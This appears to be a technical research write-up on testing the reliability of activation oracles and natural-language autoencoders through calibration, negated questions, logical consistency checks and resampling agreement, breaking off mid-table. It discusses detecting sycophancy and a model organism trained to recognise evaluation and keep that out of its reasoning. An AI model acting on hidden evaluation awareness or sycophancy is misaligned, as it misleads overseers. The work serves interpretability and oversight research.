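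Suppose four sycophantic cases have margins of −0.5, −1, −1.5 and −3, and four honest ones have −2, −2.5, −3.5 and −4. All eight are below zero, so the decoder answers "No" every time and is right half the time. But the sycophantic case has the higher margin in 14 of the 16 sycophantic-honest pairings, which gives an AUC of 0.875. Moving the cutoff from 0 to −1.75 would raise accuracy to seven out of eight.

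A fixed pull lowers every margin by the same amount, so it can ruin accuracy without changing the AUC.

AUC and half the difference both remove the pull, but AUC only measures how well the decoder ranks a collection of cases with known answers, so it can't provide an answer for a single new activation. Half the difference can, without any labels, but it requires a negated question that the decoder interprets correctly.

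A neutral baseline is a less reliable way to measure the pull toward "No". If we feed the decoder activations from a recipe and ask whether the model is being sycophantic, "No" is both the right answer and the default one, so we can't tell how much the pull contributed. The negated pair avoids this problem because averaging the two results cancels the effect of the right answer, whether that answer is "Yes" or "No".

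### How far this revises the earlier results

Jakkli and colleagues reported in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use* that oracles did little better than chance on several tasks, including detecting sycophancy. Bauer and colleagues call this "largely a calibration artifact", meaning that the oracle had the information but its cutoff was in the wrong place. Their own result supports this explanation for accuracy on their task. If the cutoff is wrong, an accuracy of 0.50 is very weak evidence about what the oracle can read.

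It is less clear that this explains the earlier sycophancy result, because Jakkli and colleagues reported an AUC, which was 0.60 when the oracle received the target model's full reply. A fixed pull does not affect an AUC calculated from margins, but it lowers one calculated from bare "Yes" and "No" answers, just as it lowers accuracy. They do not say in their post which they used. They also tested Qwen3-32B rather than Qwen3-8B, with only ten prompts that contained a hint about the user's preference and ten that didn't. If each prompt supplied one case, the standard error on an AUC of 0.60 is about 0.13, so the result is compatible with chance and, barely, with the 0.83 that Bauer and colleagues found.

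The bias isn't always toward "No". Jakkli and colleagues also asked the oracle whether the target model was missing information. It reported missing information in 59% of cases where the prompt was complete and in 78% where it wasn't. They then inserted short stretches of text from the complete cases into runs on the incomplete prompts, so that the words were identical but the model's state was not. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases. This looks like strong evidence that it wasn't reading the state, but it would be worth checking the margins first, because a count of changed answers can't detect a margin that moves without crossing the cutoff.

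A default answer to yes-or-no questions also can't explain the results on the arithmetic task, in which the oracle had to name the number the model was about to write. The oracle repeatedly answered "10" and "12" across different problems. Jakkli and colleagues point out that the right number might still have ranked high among the oracle's candidates, but they did not test this. The conference version of their work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, still describes the oracles as "at or near chance" on all three tasks. Bauer and colleagues give good reason to distrust accuracy as a measure, but they haven't overturned the rest of the earlier findings.

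### Why "not" is a poor way to negate a question

The model so far relies on the assumption that negating the question exactly reverses the activation's contribution. This depends on the decoder interpreting the negation correctly, and because the decoder is a language model, it may handle negation poorly. The evidence for this is indirect because it comes from language models that answered ordinary text questions without injected activations.

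The logical negation of "The model will recommend walking" is "It is not the case that the model will recommend walking". As a question, this becomes "Is it not the case that the model will recommend walking?", which in ordinary English invites the listener to agree that it will. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, measured how much such wordings affect models' answers. They gave 29 models premises such as "Savir is probably going to be at the party" and asked whether a conclusion followed. They switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever possible so that the models would answer directly, as oracles usually do.

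Accuracy on the plain questions was between 68% and 71% for every wording. On the negated questions it varied widely:

| Negated question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Is it false that...?" | 58.4% |
| "Is it not probable that...?" | 56.5% |
| "Is it incorrect that...?" | 56.0% |
| "Is it invalid to conclude that...?" | 48.8% |
| "Does it not follow that...?" | 29.2% |

In a closer comparison, Hasan and colleagues changed only "incorrect" to "not correct" and "invalid" to "not valid". Accuracy fell from 52.3% to 33.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "Yes" 84.5% of the time, up from 23.5%, as we would expect if it treated the question as a request for agreement.

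These may not all be mistakes. A person who answers "Yes" to "Does it not follow that Savir might be there?" usually means that it does follow. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) tested this in *Same Judgment, Different Yes* by having models begin with "yes" or "no" and continue with a sentence, and comparing the two. If "yes" always counts as affirming the positive statement, the opening word conflicted with the sentence in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative questions. The meaning of "yes" also depended on the exact wording. It affirmed the positive statement 99% of the time after "Don't you think...?", but only 22% of the time after "Do you not agree?" or "Do you not oppose?", where it usually affirmed the negative statement (e.g. "I do not agree").

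This would break the calculation of $m$ for a decoder. If the decoder treats the negated question as an invitation to agree, both margins are $m - b$, and half their difference is 0 even though the decoder has read the activation correctly. Suppose again that $b = 2$. With $m = 4$, both margins are 2, the decoder answers "Yes" twice, and $V$ is +0.76. With $m = -4$, both margins are −6 and $V$ is almost −1. The tester can tell the two problems apart because a fixed pull produces violations with the same sign on every activation, whereas violations from a misread negation rise and fall with $m$. This pattern shows up on control cases whose answers are known.

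Strong evidence in the activation may even make the misreading more likely. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Models that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer, such as "Madrid", to the negated one 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. They did so more often when they had been confident in that answer. Yoon and colleagues traced this to models handling "not" by suppressing the original answer, sometimes too weakly. If decoders work the same way, negation will fail most often where $m$ is large, which is where a fixed pull alone would produce the smallest violations.

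### The pull has several parts

A bias towards "No" can come from the word itself, its place in the list of options, or a preference for rejecting claims. Huang varied these separately. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, the violation was −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" before "no". The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the order for −0.21. Listing "no" first would therefore have given a violation of −0.49, which is still large.

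Replacing "yes" and "no" with letters doesn't necessarily remove a bias towards one answer. GPT-5.6-Luna had a violation of only −0.08 with the words. When Huang used neutral letters instead and balanced both the letters and their order, the model favoured whichever letter stood for the affirmative answer, with a bias of +0.42. The oracle test in *Telling FIBS* used A for "Yes" and B for "No", so a preference for the letter A would have looked like a preference for "Yes". Swapping the letters on half the queries would distinguish the two preferences.

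*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* provides the one direct example of varying the order. Its best result came from naming "deployment" before "evaluation", rather than from the mean of the two orders. A fixed preference for one position would have left the AUC the same for both orders and for the mean. The order therefore seems to have affected some activations more than others. If so, averaging reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

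The tester also can't infer a decoder's bias from the model it was built from. *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate bias towards "No" in every model tested on yes-or-no datasets. In the experiments of Huang, Lu and Cai, every combination of model and language was biased towards "no" on plain questions, with an average violation of about −0.22. But Hasan and colleagues found biases in both directions, and Qwen3-8B was biased towards "Yes" on their questions. Bauer and colleagues' oracle is an adapted Qwen3-8B and is biased towards "No". The tasks are very different, so this doesn't show that oracle training reversed the bias, but it does mean that the tester has to measure the bias on the decoder itself. Retraining may also change the bias. When Karvonen and colleagues varied the learning rate for their Claude oracle, its scores on yes-or-no questions sometimes rose while its scores on open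 questions fell, or the reverse.

### Writing the pair of questions

Given this evidence, "Is it true that the model will recommend walking?" and "Is it false that the model will recommend walking?" seem the best starting point. The two questions have the same structure, and "false" is hard to read as an invitation to agree. The tester asks each question twice, once ending with "Answer Yes or No" and once with "Answer No or Yes", and averages the two margins. The tester then takes half the difference between the two questions' averages. This needs four queries per activation.

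Questions of the form "Is it false that...?" still need a positive control. In tests by Hasan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B got only 36% right when the negation used words like "incorrect" or "invalid", which is supposed to be the clear kind. This was partly because most of the correct answers were "No" and the model leaned towards "Yes". Even so, a decoder built on this model could easily fail to follow the negation.

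Asking about the opposite is not a safe substitute for negating the question. A lukewarm film review is neither positive nor negative, so a decoder can correctly answer "No" to both "Is this sentiment positive?" and "Is this a negative review?" The probabilities of "Yes" for such a pair may add up to less than 1 without contradiction. Huang's "approve" and "oppose" have the same weakness, and Huang states the assumption that they are intended as complements.

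Another option is to avoid English negation. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) puts the marker "NOT:" in front of an unchanged statement and defines the marker in the prompt. It also allows "Unknown" as an answer, which is consistent if the model gives it for both the statement and its negation. The marker's meaning is clear, but the format is very different from the questions that oracles are trained on, and they may answer incorrectly for that reason alone.

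Huang, Lu and Cai recommend attaching letters to complete statements, such as "A: The model will recommend walking" and "B: The model will not recommend walking", and swapping the letters on half the queries. In their tests, judgments collected this way had a median correlation of 0.92 with judgments models gave in free sentences. A decoder's answers in this format could help check half the difference. If they clearly favor walking but half the difference is near zero, the decoder has probably misread the negated question.

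Finally, the pull may differ between the two questions. If it is $b$ for the plain question and $b'$ for the negated one, half the difference between the margins becomes $m + (b' - b)/2$. With $b = 2$, $b' = 4$ and $m = -1$, both margins are −3 and the estimate of $m$ is 0, so the evidence for driving disappears. The tester can correct for this with control activations, half of which should get "Yes" and half "No". If the two halves are about equally easy to read, their contributions cancel, and the average margin for each wording estimates that wording's pull. Subtracting each wording's average from its margin before combining the two restores the estimate to −1.

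## Entailment and mutually exclusive options

Tests based on entailment or mutually exclusive options can avoid negated questions, which only work as tests if the decoder understands the negation. For example, a consistent decoder can't be confident of "Yes" to both "Will the model recommend walking?" and "Will the model recommend driving?"

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of entailment, exclusivity or conjunction on an activation decoder. The scores described here come from research on language models that forecast events. The closest evidence on decoders comes from two studies, one that swapped the order of two options and one that found contradictions within single NLA descriptions.

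### Three constraints on one set of answers

Suppose we ask a decoder six questions about the same car-wash activation and record its probability of "Yes" to each. The numbers are invented:

| Label | Question | P(Yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | "Will the model recommend walking?" | 0.60 |
| Drive | "Will the model recommend driving?" | 0.30 |
| Other | "Will the model recommend something else or stay undecided?" | 0.25 |
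| Travel | "Will the model recommend some way of getting there?" | 0.45 |
| Close | "Will the model mention that the car wash is close?" | 0.80 |
| Walk and Close | "Will the model recommend walking and mention that the car wash is close?" | 0.75 |

None of these answers looks odd on its own, but together they break three rules.

**Entailment.** If A entails B, then $P(A) \le P(B)$, because B is true whenever A is. Recommending walking entails recommending some way of getting there, so Travel should be at least 0.60. It is 0.45, which is 0.15 below that minimum.

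**Exclusivity.** If exactly one of several options must be true, their probabilities should add up to 1. Walk, Drive and Other meet this condition if the model gives at most one recommendation, but their probabilities add up to 1.15. Other is needed because the model might not commit to Walk or Drive. Without it, the probabilities of Walk and Drive would only need to add up to at most 1.

**Conjunction.** The probability of two claims both being true has an upper and a lower limit:

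$$\max(P(A)+P(B)-1,\ 0) \le P(A \wedge B) \le \min(P(A), P(B))$$

The upper limit also follows from entailment, because "A and B" entails each of its parts. The lower limit exists because two likely claims must overlap. With Walk at 0.60 and Close at 0.80, the conjunction should lie between 0.40 and 0.60. The decoder's answer of 0.75 is again 0.15 outside the range.

### Scoring the violations

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) introduces two scores for violations like these. Its example is a forecaster that gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election.

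Their frequentist score compares the size of the gap with the noise we would expect if the forecaster had estimated each probability by simulating the future a limited number of times:

$$v = \frac{\text{gap}}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + 0.001}}$$

The sum is over the probabilities in the broken rule, and $v$ is 0 if an inequality holds. For the entailment pair, $v = 0.15/\sqrt{0.24 + 0.2475 + 0.001} = 0.21$. Paleka and colleagues count any $v$ above 0.129 as a violation. They give no formula for three exclusive options, but their derivation for a claim and its negation extends directly to that case.

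The arbitrage score treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and asks how much profit a bettor could guarantee. The bettor chooses new probabilities $p_i$ to replace the decoder's probabilities $F_i$:

$$V = \max_{p}\ \min_{\omega}\ \sum_i \ln \frac{p_i(\omega)}{F_i(\omega)}$$

Here $\omega$ ranges over the logically possible outcomes, and $p_i(\omega)$ and $F_i(\omega)$ are the probabilities that the bettor and the decoder gave to the correct answer to question $i$ in outcome $\omega$. For Walk, Drive and Other, the bettor does best with probabilities of about 0.54, 0.25 and 0.21. If the model recommends walking, the bettor loses 0.104 on the first question and gains 0.067 and 0.055 on the others, for a profit of 0.018. The profit is the same in the other two outcomes. The threshold for this score is 0.01, roughly what a forecaster gets for giving 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to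 its negation.

| Rule | Decoder's answers | Gap | Frequentist score | Arbitrage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.60 for Walk, 0.45 for Travel | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.023 |
| Exclusivity | 0.60, 0.30 and 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.018 |
| Conjunction | 0.75 for both, 0.60 for Walk | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.026 |

All three exceed both thresholds. The same gap would produce higher scores near 0 or 1. For example, an entailment pair at 0.20 and 0.05 would score 0.33 and 0.057.

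Checking each rule separately can miss much of the inconsistency. Walking and driving are mutually exclusive ways of getting there, so Travel should be at least 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90, twice the decoder's answer. The arbitrage score for Walk, Drive, Other and Travel together is 0.17, about four times the sum of the separate entailment and exclusivity scores.

The frequentist threshold of 0.129 needs adjusting for decoders. It equals $2.58/\sqrt{400}$, which corresponds to a 99% interval for a forecaster that simulates 400 futures per question. If a tester estimates the decoder's probabilities from 20 sampled answers, the threshold becomes $2.58/\sqrt{20} = 0.58$, and none of the three violations exceeds it. The entailment gap would need about 145 samples per question to exceed the threshold. Reading the probabilities from the decoder's logits avoids this sampling error, and the threshold then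 reflects only how much inconsistency the tester will tolerate.

### What each rule can catch

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can pass several of their checks by answering 50% to everything. A decoder that always answered 50%, or always 5%, would satisfy the entailment and conjunction rules. Asking about three mutually exclusive options, one of which must be true, would reveal the problem in both cases, because the answers would add up to 1.5 for the 50% decoder and 0.15 for the 5% decoder instead of 1. With only two options, the 50% decoder would pass because its answers would add up to 1.

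Entailment is also easier to satisfy by luck than negation. Two unrelated random answers will be in the right order half the time but will almost never add up to exactly 1, as negation requires. Violation rates are therefore hard to compare across rules. When Paleka and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-mini as a forecaster, it violated entailment in 18% to 27% of cases, depending on the dataset, and negation in 52% to 58%. The lower rate for entailment doesn't show that the model handles it better, since a pair of answers can break that rule in only one direction.

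A fixed pull towards "No" does not affect entailment, because it lowers both margins equally and the more probable answer stays more probable. It does affect exclusivity. Suppose the activation supports probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 for three options, and the pull lowers every margin by 2. The decoder then reports 0.24, 0.03 and 0.01, which add up to about 0.29. Given the default to "No" that Bauer and colleagues found, we should expect sums well below 1 even from oracles that can read the answer.

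The arbitrage calculation happens to correct this distortion exactly. For the bettor to make the same profit whichever option is true, the log-odds of every option must change by the same amount. Here, adding 2 to each margin restores 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Dividing each answer by the total would instead give 0.83, 0.11 and 0.05, which exaggerates the decoder's confidence in the first option.

A pull that varies with the wording can still break the entailment rule. Suppose the activation contributes a margin of 1 to Walk and 2 to Travel, but the pull lowers Walk's margin by 2 and Travel's by 4. The final margins are −1 and −2, which are in the wrong order. Removing each wording's pull, measured on control activations as for negated pairs, restores the right order.

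### Why the format decides what a test can detect

Suppose the tester lists all three options in one question and converts the decoder's score $s_i$ for each option into a probability in the usual way:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

These probabilities add up to 1 whatever the scores are, so the exclusivity rule can't fail. *Telling FIBS*, for example, uses two options and scores its oracle's answers as $P(\text{No})/(P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No}))$. This is a sensible measure of how far the oracle leans towards "No", but it and the matching share for "Yes" always add up to 1.

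Normalizing a decoder's answers to separate questions also removes evidence of inconsistency. Exactly one of Walk, Drive and Other must be true, so their probabilities should sum to 1. Answers of 0.9 for each option sum to 2.7, and answers of 0.1 for each sum to 0.3, but dividing by the total turns both sets into one third each.

Testing mutual exclusivity requires a separate yes-or-no question for each option, with no normalization across the questions. Normalizing "Yes" against "No" within a question is acceptable, because each question still gets its own probability.

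This creates a practical conflict, since constrained formats such as multiple choice may give more signal than free text, a suggestion that Torrielli and colleagues repeat. The tester can use both formats and compare the results. A forced choice between walking and driving should give the probability that the model recommends walking, given that it recommends one of the two. If separate questions give 0.60 for walking and 0.30 for driving, that probability should be 0.60/(0.60 + 0.30), or about 0.67. A forced-choice probability of only 0.40 for "walk" would be inconsistent with the separate answers, even though the forced-choice probabilities add up to 1. Paleka and colleagues use a similar check for conditional forecasts. For a decoder, the tester would need to correct the separate answers for any bias towards "No" before comparing.

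### Both questions have to be readable

An entailment test also assumes that the decoder can answer both questions from the activation, and Jo's results show how much that depends on wording. Suppose a decoder correctly answers "Yes" to the Walk question but defaults to "No" on the more unusual Travel question. It will appear to violate entailment, although it only failed to read one answer from the activation. A decoder that can't answer either question but gives the same default to both will pass.

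The entailment test misses some failures to read because the rule only works in one direction. Suppose an oracle has a blind spot for one secret word, like those Bersia and Gaintseva trained, so that it can't name "leaf" but can still tell that the secret word is part of a plant. It would answer "No" to "Is the secret word 'leaf'?" and "Yes" to "Is the secret word part of a plant?" These answers are consistent with the entailment, so the test wouldn't find the blind spot. The test would only catch an oracle that was more confident of "leaf" than of "part of a plant".

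The wording also has to make the entailment valid. "The model will recommend walking" entails "The model will recommend some way of getting there" because both describe the same future reply. But "The model is thinking about Paris" doesn't entail "The model is thinking about France", even though Paris is in France. The target model may represent Paris without representing France, so a decoder could correctly answer "Yes" to the first and "No" to the second.

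Paleka and colleagues had similar problems when they generated questions automatically. They used a language model to combine their forecasting questions into logically related sets, and a second model call to reject sets in which the logic didn't hold. For rules that combine two separate questions, they also scored about 2,000 pairs for relevance and kept the best 200, to avoid odd combinations such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Tests of decoders probably need the same precaution. A question that joins two unrelated properties of an activation may be so unlike the training data that a wrong answer is little evidence of how the decoder handles "and".

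The closest published work to a conjunction test uses linear probes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes to recognize true statements from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, then tested them on statements joined by "and" or "or". The researchers counted a probe as successful on a topic if its AUROC (also called AUC) was above 0.5. AUROC measures whether a probe tends to rank true compound statements above false ones. A probe could do this well and still give "A and B" a higher probability than "A". Each compound statement was also a new input to the target model, so the activations changed along with the logic.

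### "Evaluation or deployment" in both orders

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* comes closest to testing an oracle on opposed options. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it recognized that it was being evaluated, and to keep any mention of evaluation out of its reasoning. The sign provided a label for each prompt. They then took activations from before the sign appeared and asked an oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?"

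They used activations from three depths and asked the question with and without an instruction to answer with one of the two words. For each combination, they scored the margin under each order of the options and the mean of the two margins, which makes 18 methods.

The best method named deployment first and used activations from 75% of the model's depth, taken just before the model began to reason. Its AUC was 0.72 on a set of reasoning puzzles, 0.70 on a benchmark with adjustable hints of evaluation, 0.56 on real user conversations, and 0.52, indistinguishable from chance, on a second set of prompts with such hints. With activations from the start of the reasoning instead, the AUC on the benchmark fell from 0.70 to 0.33, so the oracle tended to rank those prompts backwards.

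The researchers do not compare the two orders side by side, so we don't know how often swapping the options changed the answer. Averaging can hide such changes. For example, if the margin for "evaluation" is 1.5 when it comes first and −0.5 when it comes second, the oracle has chosen the first option both times, but the mean of 0.5 looks like weak evidence for "evaluation". The effect of order is half the difference between the margins, or 1.0, so order matters more than content here.

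Even a comparison of the two orders would not have tested exclusivity, because the format always makes the oracle favor one option over the other. Asking about each option separately wouldn't have tested it either, since a model can be in deployment and under evaluation at once, and an oracle that answered "Yes" to both could be right. The researchers point out this overlap to explain how the model reacted to different system prompts. When the prompt said that the model was not being evaluated, the sign appeared in fewer than 1% of replies on every benchmark. When it said that an enterprise customer was using the model, the sign still appeared in 98.3% of replies to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, compared with 99.7% without that statement. A proper exclusivity test would need options that can't both be true, such as "being evaluated" and "in ordinary use with no evaluation".

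### Contradictions within one description

An NLA can break the exclusivity rule within a description, even though no question was asked. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The source text said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description gave three different real names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

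A reader can tell without seeing the source that at least two of these names must be wrong, and in fact all three are. But the description correctly indicates that the text reveals someone's real name. The invented surnames also share the letters "ell" with Grizzell, which may be a trace of the real name.

Lek and colleagues measured how common such problems are by giving a language model three tasks. In the first, it used only the description to answer questions about the source text, such as its topic or tense. In the second, it compared each claim in the description with the source text. In the third, it again used only the description and counted three kinds of writing defects: unclear wording, contradictions, and repetition or filler.

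They then retrained NLAs for three target models and tracked these measures during training. As reconstruction improved, unsupported claims and writing defects became more common. An index that averages the two correlated with reconstruction quality at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma. These correlations are weaker evidence of a link than they appear, because any two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated. The information a reader could recover about the particular source also rose during training, from about 0.6–1.1 nats to 1.2–2.4 nats in a comparison with closely related sources (one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability).

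So self-contradiction isn't a reliable sign that a description is uninformative. Descriptions from the NLAs that Anthropic released were also informative despite their unreliable claims. Using only these descriptions, the judge could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time, even though more than three quarters of the claims it checked were unsupported or contradicted by the source.

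However, Lek and colleagues count contradictions together with two other kinds of defect, so the rise could come mostly from repetition or garbled sentences. Their results are also averages over many descriptions, so contradictory descriptions could still be less informative than coherent ones from the same NLA. Researchers would have to compare the two groups at a single point in training to find out.

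Lek and colleagues attribute the problem to the standard training objective, which rewards whatever helps the reconstructor. The objective also gives no reward for some useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right still average to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess is no better than before and the description gets no reward.

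Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and asks it to remove the noise with the help of the description. Now "horizontal" is useful, because it helps the reconstructor decide between candidates that the noise has made hard to tell apart. The change reduced the errors without much effect on what a reader could learn:

| Target model | NLA | Accuracy on questions about the source | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per description |
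|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

An informative description therefore doesn't need this many defects, and removing some of them doesn't make it much more informative.

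The same may be true of oracles that answer questions. If an oracle answers "Yes" to three different names for one person, the tester should reject the names but needn't discard everything else. All three answers entail that the text contains a person's name, which the tester can ask about separately and check against a control.

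## Whether agreement predicts correct answers

Auditors don't usually know the right answer in advance, so a consistency score is only useful to them if consistent answers are right more often. Testing this requires activations whose content the researchers already know. Two groups have run such tests on oracles by asking one question many times, and Anthropic has run a similar test on NLAs by comparing descriptions of neighboring tokens. Agreement predicted correct answers in all three tests. But none compared answers to reworded, negated or logically related questions, so they are only indirect evidence about whether that kind of consistency predicts correct answers.

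### Twenty secret words

For the secret-word task, Torrielli and colleagues used a separate version of the target model to hide each of 20 words, including "moon", "flame" and "rock". They gave the model one of 100 prompts, such as "Hint me", and recorded its activations over the last tokens. They asked an oracle for the secret word, using one of three questions. This gave 6,000 samples (20 words × 100 prompts × 3 questions). They tested oracles for four target models.

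In this task, an oracle can't get the right answer through text inversion (recovering the prompt from the activations), because the prompts are the same whichever word the model is hiding. Apart from lucky guesses, a right answer has to come from something the target model added to the activations. Most audits lack this advantage because the transcript often contains clues to the answer.

To measure resampling agreement, Torrielli and colleagues drew 20 answers per sample and varied the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. At 1.0 the oracle samples from its unadjusted probabilities, and at lower temperatures it gives its most probable answer more often.

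They scored agreement in two ways. AUROC measures how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) tests whether the agreement figure can be read as a probability of being right. It sorts the answers into ten bins by agreement and averages the gap between agreement and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

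Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the bin's accuracy and average agreement. If answers with 90% agreement are right 70% of the time, their bin has a gap of 0.2.

These are the results at temperature 1.0:

| Target model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.2% | 0.057 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 22.5% | 0.147 | 0.85 |
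| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 0.177 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42.9% | 0.134 | 0.89 |

Agreement therefore separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well on all four oracles, though less well on Gemma-2-9B. Both calibration error and AUROC are necessary, because a useless confidence measure can have a low calibration error. For example, a method that gave every Qwen3-8B answer a confidence of 0.40 would have almost no calibration error but an AUROC of 0.5.

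These figures are less certain than 6,000 samples would suggest, because the samples all come from the same 20 words and some words are much easier to read than others. The Qwen3-8B oracle named "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12% of the time. The Gemma-2-9B oracle never named "wave" or "song".

The results also apply less well to new content. Torrielli and colleagues fitted curves that convert agreement into a probability of being right. On Gemma-2-9B, one curve had a calibration error of 0.010 on new samples of the words used to fit it, but 0.099 when it was fitted on ten words and tested on the other ten. Auditors are in the second situation, because the content they are interested in is usually unlabeled.

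### What repeated sampling measures

Resampling agreement estimates the probability that the oracle assigns to its most common answer. More samples make the estimate more precise, but the benefit levels off quickly. On Qwen3-8B, AUROC was 0.81 with three samples and about 0.83 with ten or twenty.

As expected, the oracle's token probabilities predict correct answers about as well as agreement across twenty samples does. Torrielli and colleagues took one greedy answer, used the probability of the answer word as the confidence, and got an AUROC of 0.84 on both Qwen oracles. Calibration on Qwen3-8B was much worse, at 0.255, but a tester who only wants to rank answers gains little from drawing the other nineteen samples.

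The agreement figure also depends heavily on temperature. On Gemma-2-9B, the calibration error fell from 0.61 at temperature 0.3 to 0.04 at 1.75. A report that the oracle agreed with itself 80% of the time is therefore hard to interpret without the temperature. Torrielli and colleagues recommend choosing the temperature at which average agreement equals accuracy, which requires some labeled examples. Temperature has less effect on how well agreement ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. AUROC on Qwen3-8B stayed between 0.78 and 0.83 at every temperature they tried.

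One of their methods is closer to a consistency test because it changes the oracle's input instead of repeating the same query. They injected the activation at five strengths, from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal, and measured how often the greedy answers matched. AUROC was 0.76 on Qwen3-8B, 0.73 on Qwen3.6-27B, 0.68 on Gemma-3-27B and 0.50, or chance, on Gemma-2-9B. This was worse than resampling on every oracle, perhaps partly because five answers allow only a few levels of agreement. Still, the results show that agreement under a deliberate change isn't necessarily a better guide to correctness than agreement under repetition.

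Asking the oracle to check its own answers worked badly. In a pilot with 30 samples, Torrielli and colleagues asked the oracle whether its answer was true, and the probability of "yes" had an AUROC of 0.44. The oracle tended to confirm any phrase that sounded like a possible secret, including "secret" and "password". When they instead asked both Qwen oracles for a confidence from 0 to 100, the AUROC was 0.52 for one and 0.40 for the other.

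They had more success with five verbal labels from "very low" to "very high". The oracle nearly always chose "very high", but the probabilities it assigned to the five labels separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.96 in the same pilot. When the oracle defaulted to "No", the useful information was likewise in its scores.

### Free text and forced choice

If the tester knows the possible answers, a forced-choice version of the task works better than resampling. A program scores each of the 20 secret words as a possible answer, picks the most probable, and uses that word's share of the total probability across all 20 as the confidence. Torrielli and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96 with this method. Accuracy on Qwen3-8B rose from 41% to 65%, so the two formats must have given different answers on at least 24% of the samples.

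The main reason is that in free text, generic words such as "secret" and "password" take probability away from the right word. Here is an invented example in which the secret is "flame":

| Answer | Probability in free text | Probability in forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| "secret" | 0.40 | Not an option |
| "fire" | 0.15 | Not an option |
| "flame" | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| The other 19 secret words | 0.05 | 0.17 |
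| Anything else | 0.15 | Not an option |

In free text the most common answer is "secret", which is wrong and has agreement of about 40%, while in forced choice the answer is "flame". In both formats the oracle favors "flame" over the other 19 secret words by five to one. The answers differ because free text also allows "secret", which is not an option in forced choice. A tester who compared only the answers would record an inconsistency.

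Guessing explains only about 3 percentage points of the improvement, because the free-text answer was wrong 59% of the time and choosing at random from 20 words would correct one in twenty of those errors. The list can also help because the Qwen3-8B oracle's wrong answers were often related to the right word, such as "fire" for "flame", "sky" for "cloud" or "music" for "song". If "flame" is the only word on the list to do with fire, an oracle that has read only a general idea of fire will still choose it, so the 65% may overstate how often the oracle read the exact word. A list that also contained "fire" and "candle" would help to show whether the oracle had read the exact word or only the general idea.

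The difference in AUROC may also only partly reflect the quality of the confidence measure, because forced choice produces different answers and its AUROC is therefore calculated on a different set of right and wrong cases. Forced choice always returns a word from the list, even if the true answer isn't there, and an auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal has no such list.

### Passing and failing a consensus filter

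Resampling can also be used to filter out answers with low agreement. Bauer and colleagues tried this on the secret-word task, where accuracy before filtering was 46.6%. They drew ten answers per item and kept only the items on which at least 80% of the answers agreed. This left 19.4% of the items, and accuracy on those was 94.3%.

We can work out from these figures how strong the evidence is in each direction, assuming that the filter doesn't change an item's answer. Out of 1,000 items:

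| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the filter | 183 | 11 | 194 |
| Fails the filter | 283 | 523 | 806 |
| Total | 466 | 534 | 1,000 |

About 39% of right answers pass (183 of 466), compared with 2% of wrong ones (11 of 534), so a right answer is about 19 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. Failing is much weaker evidence that an answer is wrong, because about 61% of right answers also fail. Wrong answers fail about 98% of the time, which is only about 1.6 times as often. More than a third of the answers discarded for failing are correct.

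An auditor who wants a few reliable claims might accept this. But low agreement doesn't mean that the activation lacks the answer. An oracle whose answers are spread over "flame", "fire" and "candle" has extracted real information from the activation, yet it will still fail a test of agreement.

The 94.3% depends on how often the oracle was right to begin with. To apply the filter elsewhere, we multiply the prior odds of being right by 19:

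| Accuracy before filtering | Accuracy among answers that pass |
|---|---|
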